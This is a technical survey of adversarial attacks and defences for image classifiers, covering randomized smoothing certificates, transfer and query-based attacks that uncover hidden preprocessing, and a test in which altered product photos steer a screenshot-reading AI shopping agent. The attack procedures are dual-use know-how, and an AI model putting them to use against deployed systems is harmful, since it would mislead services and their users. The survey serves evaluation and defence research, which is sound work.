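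Suppose that, for any image within the attacker's budget, changing the mask alters one label's lead over another by at most η. If the attacker finds such an image on which a wrong label leads by more than η under one mask, that image fools the network under every mask. A network whose outputs vary less with the mask has a smaller η, so not knowing the mask hinders the attacker less.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with SAP on CIFAR-10 fit this account. They trained networks at different dropout rates, added SAP to each, and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack.

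| Dropout rate in training | Clean accuracy with SAP | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.07% | 54.44% |
| 0.1 | 75.69% | 64.44% |
| 0.3 | 76.39% | 77.78% |
| 0.5 | 78.12% | 78.89% |
| 0.7 | 78.15% | 85.56% |
| 0.9 | 68.35% | 70.00% |

Increasing the dropout rate in training, up to 0.7, made the network more accurate with SAP switched on, but also easier to attack. At 0.9, accuracy and the attack's success rate both fell, perhaps because so much dropout interfered with learning. The attack was weak against random defences, so its success rates partly reflect how much the masks disturbed its gradients. That disturbance also shrinks as the network learns to tolerate missing units.

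### When a random classifier can help

Dhillon and colleagues argued for SAP using game theory, treating attack and defence as a zero-sum game. In such games, each side's best strategy is often to choose at random.

Suppose a defender has two classifiers, A and B, and an attacker can perturb an image in two ways, one that fools only A and one that fools only B. If the defender always uses the same classifier, an attacker who knows which one it is succeeds every time. If the defender picks one at random for each prediction, either perturbation succeeds only half the time, so accuracy on this image rises from 0% to 50%.

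The argument fails if a third perturbation fools both classifiers. Thinned networks share their weights, and Carlini and Wagner nearly always found a single image that worked across masks, though it needed larger changes. Dropout may give some protection against an attacker with one try when the budget is large enough to fool individual masks but too small for one perturbation to work across them.

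That protection disappears if the attacker can keep trying. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) named this problem the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. In the game with two classifiers, an attacker who submits the same image ten times has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once.

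Lucas and colleagues propose removing the randomness by resetting the random seed before each prediction. With dropout, this would mean using the same masks every time, so an attacker would gain nothing by resubmitting an image. However, an attacker who learns the fixed draw can target it directly. To measure how much this would reduce robustness, they ran PGD on random and fixed versions of three defences, none of which used dropout. For two of the defences, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust, one even with a single noisy copy of the image per prediction and the other once each prediction used enough copies.

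The third, DiffPure, kept 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random noise and 67% with fixed noise. It kept 83% when it switched between two fixed noise patterns, and with three it matched the random version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising itself.

However, an attacker facing only three known patterns could average over all three exactly. If PGD did no better against three patterns than against unlimited randomness, the changing gradients probably weakened the attack in both cases. When Liu and Wei later gave the attacker the random draws, accuracy fell much further than Lucas and colleagues had measured. Removing the randomness can therefore hurt the defender when the attacker has only one try. It makes the most sense when attackers can easily retry, or when researchers need to test a defence without random noise in the gradients.

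Lucas and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2022) to support their view that randomness does not help many defences against a white-box attacker. They accept that it makes query-based attacks harder. They also accept that when a defence combines predictions on many noisy copies of an image, known properties of the noise can help prove that no small perturbation changes the result.

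## Random noise with a provable guarantee

A better attack may lower the accuracy measured for test-time dropout and diffusion purification. Randomised smoothing also classifies many random versions of an image, but it makes them by adding a known kind of noise to the pixels. The defender can then calculate how large a perturbation would have to be before the majority label could change. This gives certified robustness, a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the prediction.

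An earlier method, PixelDP, already came with a proof for this kind of noise, but it guaranteed a smaller budget than it could have. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest budget that the votes alone can justify. Their method starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier g:

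g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The system adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies the noisy copy, repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

### The certified radius

Suppose the base classifier gives the winning label to at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. The smoothed classifier then returns the same label for every image closer to x than

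R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

measured in the L2 norm. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It gives the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount t produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of t·√3072, so the radius covers every L-infinity attack up to 0.64/√3072, or about 3/255. Covering the usual budget of 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74, and at this noise level the winning label would need about 99.975% of the votes to reach it.

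### Why it holds against every attack

An attacker who adds δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ without changing its shape. The old and new clouds overlap, so many noisy copies could have come from either image. The base classifier gives such a copy the same label either way, which limits how many votes the attacker can take from the winning label.

To find that limit, Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier would lose the most votes. It gives the winning label to the pictures most typical of the old cloud compared with the new one, until those pictures make up a share p of the old cloud. How typical a picture is of either cloud depends only on its position along the direction of δ. The worst possible classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the attack, the winning label keeps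 a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than R. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves the winning label with at least 61% of the votes.

Every other base classifier with the same p does at least as well. The proof makes no assumption about the network's architecture, weights or gradients, or about how the attacker chose δ, so it covers BPDA, EOT and future attacks. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that this independence from the model lets a defender apply smoothing to any classifier without modifying it.

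The radius can't be any larger without more information about the classifier, because for any longer perturbation there is a base classifier with the same votes that the perturbation would fool. Two-class linear classifiers reach this limit. Smoothing leaves all their decisions unchanged, and the certified radius equals the input's true distance to the decision boundary, so smoothing measures their robustness without increasing it.

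### Counting the votes

Finding p exactly for a neural network would take infinitely many noisy copies, so the defender estimates it. The standard procedure classifies 100 copies to guess the most common label, then classifies 100,000 new ones to count how often that label appears. The count has to use new copies because the label may have been the most common in the first 100 by chance, and including those copies would then inflate the estimate of p.

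The defender then computes a lower bound on p, usually by the Clopper-Pearson method. The bound is the smallest p for which a count at least as high as the observed one has a probability of 0.1% or more. If 90,300 of 100,000 copies receive the winning label, the lower bound is about 0.900, as in the worked example. If 903 of 1,000 copies receive it, the share is the same, but the bound is only about 0.87, and the radius falls from 0.64 to about 0.56. If the bound is one half or less, the system abstains, returning neither a label nor a radius.

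The number of copies also limits the radius the defender can certify. When all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n). This caps the radius at about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies and 3.2σ for 10,000, even if the classifier would never change its answer.

Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes far fewer noisy copies of the image. The system takes a vote over the copies and abstains if a statistical test cannot separate the top two labels. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which may bring the winning label's share of the vote close to one half, so that the system often abstains. The certificate limits the attacker's ability to obtain a different label, but does not guarantee that the system will return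 a label at all.

In use, the system may receive an image that an attacker has already altered. If it certifies that image with a radius of 0.64, and the attacker changed the original by less than 0.64, the original would get the same label.

### Putting a denoiser first

The certificate is useful only if the base classifier can recognise noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same level of noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a trained denoiser D in front of an existing classifier f, so the base classifier's output for an image x with noise η is f(D(x + η)).

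"Denoised Smoothing" trains a denoiser partly to reproduce the clean image and partly to make the classifier return the same label as it does for the clean image. With an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this raised the share of images correctly classified with a certified radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. When gradients through the classifier were unavailable, training the denoiser on substitute networks raised the share to 31%. The paper also applies the method to four commercial image-recognition services without access to the underlying models.

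This denoiser has an easier task than the ones Gu and Rigazio or Liao and colleagues used, because it has to remove only the Gaussian noise that the defender added, not the attacker's perturbation. If it works badly, the winning label gets fewer votes and the radius shrinks, but the certificate remains valid.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. They chose the point in the model's noise schedule that matched σ and ran the model once to estimate the clean image. Running the usual sequence of denoising steps gave sharper images, but each step added fresh noise and the model sometimes generated details belonging to another class.

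Diffusion models denoise well partly because they are trained on many noise levels. On CIFAR-10 images with a noise level of 0.5, a classifier's accuracy was 60.1% when the denoiser was trained only at that level and 72.3% when it was trained on the full range.

### How this differs from dropout and plain purification

DiffPure also adds Gaussian noise and removes it with a diffusion model, but its robustness has only been measured by attacking it. Liu and Wei attribute part of that robustness to randomness that misleads the attacker's search. Smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input and calculates how far any perturbation could shift that vote, so its certificate holds even if the attacker's search is easy.

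A defender can also take a vote over predictions made with test-time dropout, but dropout's randomness is inside the network. Changing the image does not simply shift a known distribution of inputs, and the dropout rate does not bound how much the votes could change. A defender could use dropout inside the base classifier of a smoothed system, since the proof allows that classifier to be random, but the guarantee would still come from the Gaussian noise on the image.

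The proof applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, but a real system samples only some of it. The defender must therefore draw new samples each time and keep them secret from the attacker.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, apart from the small statistical error in the votes.

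On ImageNet, PixelDP had certified 16% of images at a radius of 0.5. The table shows later results, using the best noise level for each radius. The clean accuracies are for the lowest noise levels and fall as noise increases.

| Method | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 500 |
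| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 1,000 |
| Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 500 |
| Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 100 |

Lei and colleagues combined denoising and classification in one network. They trained it first to give an image similar internal features at neighbouring noise levels, then to label noisy images directly. They report better results than diffusion denoising at every radius, but they compared against their own re-run of that method with a smaller classifier, which certified only 61.0% at a radius of 0.5. The original 2022 diffusion denoising result is still better than theirs at radii of 0.5 and 1.0.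 Their gain in speed is clearer. With 10,000 copies, a smaller version of their network certified an image in 6 seconds, while diffusion denoising took almost four minutes.

Hedayatnia and colleagues, who trained the classifier to cope with the denoiser's mistakes, report the highest figures. They adjusted the added noise by a gradient step so that the denoised image misled the classifier more, then trained the classifier on that image with its correct label. They used only 100 test images, so each figure has a standard error of four to five percentage points. In the same study, a classifier trained on randomly noised and denoised images scored 68%, 59% and 49% at the first three radii, so choosing the noise added 5 to 7 points.

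Progress on CIFAR-10 has been similar. At a radius of 0.5, the standard L2 budget, certified accuracy rose from 43% in 2019 to 65.5% in 2022 with a classifier pretrained on a larger dataset. A WideResNet-28-10 without that extra data reached 63.8%. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison kept 78.80% accuracy under attack at the same radius, but no proof supports that figure. At a radius of 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 46.6%, up from 22% in 2019.

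Radii differ partly because of the noise level. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides the object, which lowers accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore uses a second network to choose the noise level for each image. An attacker might try to change that choice, so the method also smooths the second network and certifies that its choice stays constant. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii.

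Their method certified 45.27% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and 17.84% at 1.25, whereas a fixed σ of 0.25 certified 57.02% at 0.5 and none at 1.25. The benefit is less clear on ImageNet, where a single system covers both radii but loses some accuracy at each. Their method certified 60.6% of images at 0.5, compared with 64.4% for a fixed σ of 0.5, and 17.0% at 2.0, compared with 24.0% for a fixed σ of 1.0.

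### Small radii and one norm

These radii are small for large photographs. An L2 perturbation of length 1.0 can change one colour value across the full brightness range, or 1,000 values by about 8 of the 255 steps each. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture, it changes each value by less than one step. Covering the L-infinity budget of 4/255 would take an L2 radius of about 6.1, three times the largest in the table.

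High resolution doesn't remove this problem. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images tolerate a higher σ because averaging over neighbouring pixels cancels some of the noise. If an image is four times as wide and high, the noise and the certified L2 radius can both be about four times as large. But the L2 norm of a fixed change to every pixel also grows fourfold, so the L-infinity budget the certificate covers stays the same.

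On CIFAR-10, a radius of 1.75 covers an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Sun and colleagues certified 8.83% of images at that radius, while Amini and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 75.28% correctly under AutoAttack. The certified figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy, the AutoAttack figure is an upper bound, and they come from different systems, but the gap shows how few images smoothing can currently certify at the budget most CIFAR-10 studies use.

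Gaussian noise naturally protects against L2 changes, while other norms need different noise or a different analysis. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists several extensions. The L2 results above cover a rotation or shift of the picture only if the resulting pixel changes fit within the radius.

### Cost and statistical error

Noise also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The classifier in the 2022 ImageNet study scored 88.6% without smoothing, 82.8% with σ = 0.25 and 60.0% with σ = 1.0.

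Certification takes far more computation than ordinary prediction. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet picture, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for 50,000 pictures at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting without certifying takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. A defender who accepts a smaller radius can also certify with fewer copies, as in the example with 1,000 votes.

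Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because the votes are only a sample. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a method with deterministic guarantees, argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable where security requires certainty, and that reducing the risk takes many more copies. The second point is too strong for the worked example, where cutting the permitted risk to one in a million with the same 90,300 votes out of 100,000 lowers the radius only from 0.641 to about 0.637. The risk still never reaches zero, which matters if the application needs an absolute guarantee.

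A certificate also does not guarantee that the label is correct. If the denoiser turns most noisy copies of a cat image into images the classifier labels "dog", the system can certify "dog" with a large radius. Certified accuracy excludes these errors because the tester knows the correct labels, but a deployed system cannot distinguish them from correct answers.

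## Attackers who know only part of the defence

Someone attacking a commercial image-recognition service usually knows neither the model's weights nor its defences, and can only submit pictures and read the answers. The US standards agency NIST calls this a black-box attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) and considers it the most practical kind, since it needs only the interface that ordinary customers use. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the network's architecture but not its weights.

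A defended system can keep three things secret: the classifier's weights, the preprocessing step in front of it, and the random numbers drawn for each prediction. Nobody can guess millions of weights, but many systems use a model whose weights anyone can download. The preprocessing step is easier to guess because only a few are common. The random numbers are unpredictable, but an attacker can average over them or retry the attack.

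A defence can also look stronger than it is when the attacker in a test doesn't know about it. Bhagoji and colleagues' attack on a linear classifier defended with PCA worked about ten times as often once it took the projection into account.

### Secret weights

Attackers have fooled commercial systems without seeing their weights. The 2022 survey *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* describes early attacks on Amazon's and Google's machine-learning platforms and a later, successful one on Google Cloud Vision, an image classifier. But an attacker who can't query the target has to rely on adversarial examples made for another model, which often fail to transfer when the perturbation budget is small.

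Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured this on 500 ImageNet-style photographs. They built adversarial examples with full access to one classifier, then tested them on classifiers of other designs without querying those classifiers or adjusting the attack. The table shows the other classifiers' average error rate. OPS is an attack designed to transfer between classifiers.

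| Classifiers | Attack | Budget 4/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| Ordinary | OPS | 14.3% | 71.9% |
| Adversarially trained | PGD | 5.8% | 37.2% |
| Adversarially trained | OPS | 5.9% | 48.5% |

Keeping the weights secret stopped most of these attacks at a perturbation size of 4/255 but gave much less protection at 16/255, where the result depended heavily on the attacker's own model. PGD examples made on an adversarially trained network fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for examples made on an ordinary network.

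Wang and colleagues prefer the smaller budget because a large perturbation may damage the picture enough to cause errors even in models that share no weakness. The cause of the errors matters for explaining why attacks transfer, but as long as people can still recognise the picture, the defender gets a wrong label either way.

### A secret purifier in front of a known classifier

The same study also tested the opposite case, where the attacker knows the classifier but not the purifier that cleans its input. Every system used the same ordinary ResNet-50 with a different purifier. A company would be in a similar position if it put a private filter in front of a public model.

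The attacker used a substitute purifier, a diffusion model that adds 150 steps' worth of noise and removes it in three long steps. The attacker ran PGD through the substitute and the classifier for 40 steps, averaging over five random draws at each step, with a budget of 4/255. Wang and colleagues then ran the attacked images through eight other purifiers. For comparison, they also attacked the classifier alone and the classifier behind a simple mean filter. The table shows how often each system was wrong.

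| Secret purifier | No attack | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack through a mean filter | Attack through the diffusion substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 100.0% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 11.0% | 32.8% | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6% | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 44.4% | 80.8% |
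| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 4.4% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

Attacking through the diffusion substitute raised the average error rate across the eight purifiers from 16.5% to 79.5%. The study's headline figure of 80.4% also includes the classifier with no purifier. At 8/255, the attack succeeded against every purifier at least 97% of the time.

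The low error rates in the mean-filter column show that an attacker who knows the classifier also needs a suitable substitute for the purifier. In another control, the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, which general damage to the image would rarely do. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack still succeeded between 62.0% and 96.6% of the time.

A third control is less convincing. The test was supposed to include only images that every system classified correctly before the attack, yet the systems misclassified 2.2% to 13.0% of them with no attack. Randomness could explain this for the diffusion purifiers, but not for JPEG and the mean filter, which always process an image the same way. Some of the attack's successes may therefore be errors the systems would have made anyway. Subtracting all of these errors would still leave an average success rate of about 72%.

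The results for the diffusion purifiers are the least surprising, because four of the five use the same 150 steps of noise as the substitute. This makes the attack close to the one Lee and Kim ran with full knowledge of DiffPure. The attack fooled JPEG and the mean filter even more often, although they work quite differently from a diffusion model.

Wang and colleagues explain this by measuring which parts of a cleaned image still respond to small changes in the input. These parts overlapped for every pair of purifiers, and the stronger purifiers left fewer of them. A perturbation that survives a strong purifier therefore tends to survive a weak one, but not the reverse.

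The study didn't test a system that hides both its purifier and its weights, so these success rates don't apply to one. Hiding both would probably protect the system better, because attacks on ordinary classifiers transferred poorly at 4/255.

### Discovering the preprocessing step with queries

An attacker who can query the system doesn't have to rely on transfer. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the returned label, and described such attacks as more robust to simple defences than those that use gradients or scores. However, *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) found that even routine image preprocessing greatly weakens decision-based attacks.

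They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with an untargeted method that uses only the returned label, and measured the average L2 change needed to fool the model.

| Step before the classifier | Attacker ignores the step | Attacker knows the step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
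| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels, blending neighbours | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| SwinIR, a trained denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |
| Hyperprior, a learned compressor | 25.1 | 15.8 |

The attacker who ignores the step wastes much of the perturbation on changes that never reach the classifier. Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by sampling single pixels discards about 20 of every 21. If the attacker spreads a change evenly over all the original pixels, its L2 norm is √21, or about 4.6, times the norm of the part that survives. This matches the measured increase from 3.6 to 16.5. The unaware attack's progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and it never caught up.

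To get round resizing, the attacker submits pictures that are already 224 pixels wide, which the system leaves at that size. Once the attack has turned the small picture u into an adversarial one, u′, the attacker computes the smallest change to the full-size picture x that shrinks to the same result:

x′ = x + M⁺(u′ − u).

M is the matrix for the resizing, and its pseudo-inverse M⁺ gives the change to the large picture with the smallest L2 norm. For example, if the system averages two pixels and the attacker needs the average to rise by 0.1, the smallest solution raises both by 0.1. The L2 norm of the change is then 0.14, compared with 0.1 after resizing, although neither pixel changes by more than 0.1. This helps explain why a resize that blends neighbouring pixels still appears to offer some protection when the change to the large picture is measured in L2 norm.

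Attacking rounding or JPEG compression requires a different method, because their output can take only certain values. The attacker applies the preprocessing step to each trial image before submitting it, so that the search concentrates on changes the step doesn't remove. The attacker then uses a smooth approximation of the step to propagate the estimated gradient back to the original pixels.

Against this attack, JPEG made the classifier easier to fool than no preprocessing did, possibly because a tiny change can push a rounded value to the next level and so change the classifier's input much more. The pattern was less clear for targeted attacks, where one of two methods needed a slightly larger change with JPEG than without it.

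Knowing the defence helped the attacker less against the trained denoiser, the learned compressor, and several steps in a row. In one targeted test, combining shrinking, cropping and JPEG compression raised the change an unaware attacker needed from 19.1 to 283.1. An attacker who knew all three steps still needed a change of 153.7.

Sitawarin and colleagues also showed how to identify a hidden step from the returned labels:

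1. Find two images that differ by one brightness level in a single pixel but receive different labels. This takes about 40 queries. The pair lies so close to the boundary between the labels that almost any further change will give both images the same label.
2. Guess the preprocessing step, and alter both images in a way that this step would cancel out.
3. Submit the altered images. If the guess is right, the classifier receives exactly what it received before and the labels still differ. If the guess is wrong, at least one label will probably change, and the attacker tries another guess.

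Each experiment tested this on ten models sampled from those hosted publicly on Hugging Face. Finding the size of a crop took 52 queries on average, and finding the JPEG quality took 70. Identifying a resize took 49 queries when the attacker tried only common settings and 632 when they considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels. Even 632 queries add about 6% to an attack that uses 10,000 queries on its first image, and the attacker doesn't have to repeat them for later images.

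Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that identifying the preprocessing matters more than choosing a strong attack. Their results support this for resizing but not for cropping. With resizing, the weakest informed attack needed a change of 5.8, while the strongest uninformed one needed 16.5. With cropping, the weakest informed attack also needed 5.8, but the strongest uninformed one needed only 4.2.

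The guessing method also works only if the attacker's list includes the real preprocessing step. The list will include a standard resize, but probably not a denoiser with privately trained weights.

### Secret random draws

Random noise interferes with query attacks more directly. Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a little noise to each input hindered every label-only attack then available.

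These attacks work near the boundary between two labels, where they test whether a slight change makes the wrong label more likely. Suppose a change raises the probability of the wrong label from 50% to 52%. After 2,500 queries with the changed picture, the measured percentage has a standard error of one percentage point, half the difference the attacker is trying to detect. A full attack needs many such comparisons.

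An attacker with a copy of the model can do the averaging privately and avoid these queries. The copy doesn't have to be exact, since Carlini and Wagner's attack on the dropout detector usually fooled a separately trained network too.

A defender could also choose a purifier at random for each image. Wang and colleagues warn that this won't help much if the purifiers share weaknesses. In their test, the attack through the diffusion substitute fooled each of the eight purifiers more than half the time.

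### A test with an AI shopping agent

Some AI agents browse the web by looking at screenshots, which often contain pictures supplied by strangers. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested an agent that used Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model that processes images and text. The agent had to choose a requested product from a shop page showing five. The attacker could alter the photo of one of the other four to make the agent choose it instead.

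Each pixel value could change by up to 64/255, eight times the usual limit on CIFAR-10, so the changes were visible. Two people who checked a sample of the altered photos still identified the products at least as accurately as in unaltered photos.

The unaware attacker knew the model and the task but not the defence, and prepared eight perturbations for each page. A page counted as correct only if none of the eight misled the agent. Three were designed to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur, since websites often process the pictures that sellers upload.

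The aware attacker started from the unaware attacker's perturbation and ran another 60 gradient steps through the defence. It used BPDA for JPEG and averaged over two noise draws per step for the random defences. The table shows the agent's accuracy on 60 pages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column shows how much each defence lowered accuracy on 200 unaltered pages.

| Defence | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker | Loss on clean pages |
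|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 8.3% (1.7–16.7) | 3.0 points |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 39.6% (28.3–51.3) | 12.1% (5.0–20.0) | 3.4 points |
| DC-4 | 87.5% (79.2–94.2) | 57.5% (45.0–70.0) | 3.0 points |
| DC-4+ | 89.2% (81.7–95.8) | 80.8% (70.8–90.0) | 5.3 points |

With JPEG, the agent chose correctly on 24 of the 60 pages against the unaware attacker and on 5 against the aware one. Some of that drop may come from the aware attacker's extra 60 steps rather than its knowledge of the defence. JPEG helped only a little even against the unaware attacker, whose perturbations made the undefended agent choose the wrong product on 43 pages, leaving at most 17 correct.

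An attacker can prepare for a defence without knowing exactly what it is. Lin and colleagues showed this with a model that had to answer questions about 126 photographs containing text. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the defence was JPEG compression at quality 20. Accuracy was 66.9% when the attacker had prepared for JPEG qualities from 60 to 95. It fell to 57.1% when the attacker added a perturbation designed for qualities from 10 to 95.

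DC-4 and DC-4+ are adapted from Divide-and-Conquer, one of the diffusion purifiers in the transfer study. They clean the page in overlapping tiles at its original resolution and add more noise to the areas the model responds to most strongly. DC-4+ also adds extra noise elsewhere. Tiling matters because text is easily lost when the page is shrunk. When Lin and colleagues shrank the text photographs to the diffusion model's usual 256 by 256 pixels, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 35.7 percentage points.

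Both purifiers retained far more accuracy than JPEG or noise, but Lin and colleagues call the results under the aware attack upper bounds. They extended the attack from 60 to 180 steps on 20 pages, with one restart. DC-4's accuracy changed by only 2.5 points, while a simpler diffusion purifier's fell by 15. The 20 pages seem to have been easier than the full set, since DC-4 was still 97.5% accurate on them after 60 steps. This test therefore provides limited evidence that the attack had found the most harmful perturbations.

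### What secrecy is worth

In its voluntary guide, NIST warns that many defences are used because they appear to work, without proof that they are secure, so they may fail as attackers find new techniques. It also classes adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, which it says are studied mainly to test systems against worst-case attackers and to evaluate mitigations. For that purpose, the relevant accuracy for JPEG in the shop test is 8.3% rather than 40.0%.

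Preprocessing that takes little compute is still useful in practice because it can stop attacks that someone has copied from elsewhere or built for the public version of a model. In the transfer study, the attack on the classifier alone raised the error rate of the system with DiffPure only slightly, from 4.8% to 6.0%. Preprocessing also makes query attacks harder for anyone who doesn't investigate it, which may be enough if the service limits queries and the attacker has easier targets.

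The objection is that this extra work is often small and the attacker needs to do it only once. A few hundred queries can reveal a standard resize, and an attacker can use one substitute purifier to attack many others. The defender may not notice that an attacker has learned the secret, and may keep relying on accuracy measured against attackers who didn't know it. Replacing the exposed step with another common one may not help, since an attack built with a strong substitute can fool both.

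The protection secrecy provides depends mainly on which part of the defence is secret and whether an attacker has a reason to return. A private filter in front of a public model offers little protection from someone who plans to attack it repeatedly. Private weights offer more when the budget is small and the attacker can't send many queries, but the defender should treat this protection as an addition to the accuracy measured against an informed attacker.

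## What re-evaluations of published defences found

By 2020, researchers who proposed a defence nearly always tested it against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to defeat that defence. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share who did so was close to zero in 2017 and a third in 2018. They re-evaluated thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, to find out whether the new tests were adequate. Ten of the thirteen papers included an explicit adaptive test, but better attacks at least partly defeated every defence.

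### Thirteen defences and their proposers' tests

Tramèr and colleagues looked for defences that each illustrated a different idea, and when they expected two to fail for the same reason, they took only one. They report results for all thirteen defences they originally selected, so they didn't drop any that held up. One is for speech recognition and the rest are for image classifiers. Before publishing, they sent their findings to the teams behind all thirteen defences. Twelve replied and confirmed that the evaluations were accurate.

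The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for some of the image defences.

| Defence | L-infinity budget | Proposers' attack | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained to disagree | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, ordinary training | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
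| Class detectors with a separate classifier | 8/255 | 30% | 11% |
| Class detectors alone | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

Mixup inference blends each image with several others before classifying it. The underlying network had gone through a form of adversarial training and kept 42.5% accuracy without blending, so the blending added about one percentage point.

Some defences were originally tested with attacks that stopped too early. The first ensemble in the table was tested with three close variants of PGD, each run for ten steps of one tenth of the budget. With these settings, a pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction, and one that starts at a random value may not reach it even then. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and three restarts brought it to 7%. A different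 kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

Other researchers tested their own defences with overly complicated attacks. One detector rejects an image if random noise changes the prediction, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the label. To get past both checks, its developers combined four loss terms, most without weights to balance them. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial image that the model misclassified with high confidence, then used binary search to move it back towards the original until it passed both checks. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

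### ME-Net and the class detectors

ME-Net combines random masking with a form of dimensionality reduction. It drops pixels at random, treats the image as a matrix with missing entries, and fills them in by assuming the matrix has low rank. The classifier trains on the reconstructed images.

ME-Net's original evaluation used PGD with BPDA, replacing the whole preprocessing step with the identity when computing gradients. It restarted the attack several times but computed each gradient from a single random mask. Tramèr and colleagues added EOT with 40 masks per attack step, which produced the lower figures in the table.

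The same network keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, but 32% when ME-Net is added. This is probably because ME-Net's training also used the single-mask attack, so the network learned to resist only a weak attack.

Some of the ordinarily trained version's remaining accuracy seems to be real. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the masking and rebuilding and attacked the classifier directly, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged pictures had apparently given it somewhat more robust features. The low-rank step contributed less during prediction, since on CIFAR-10 its output was nearly identical to the masked picture it received.

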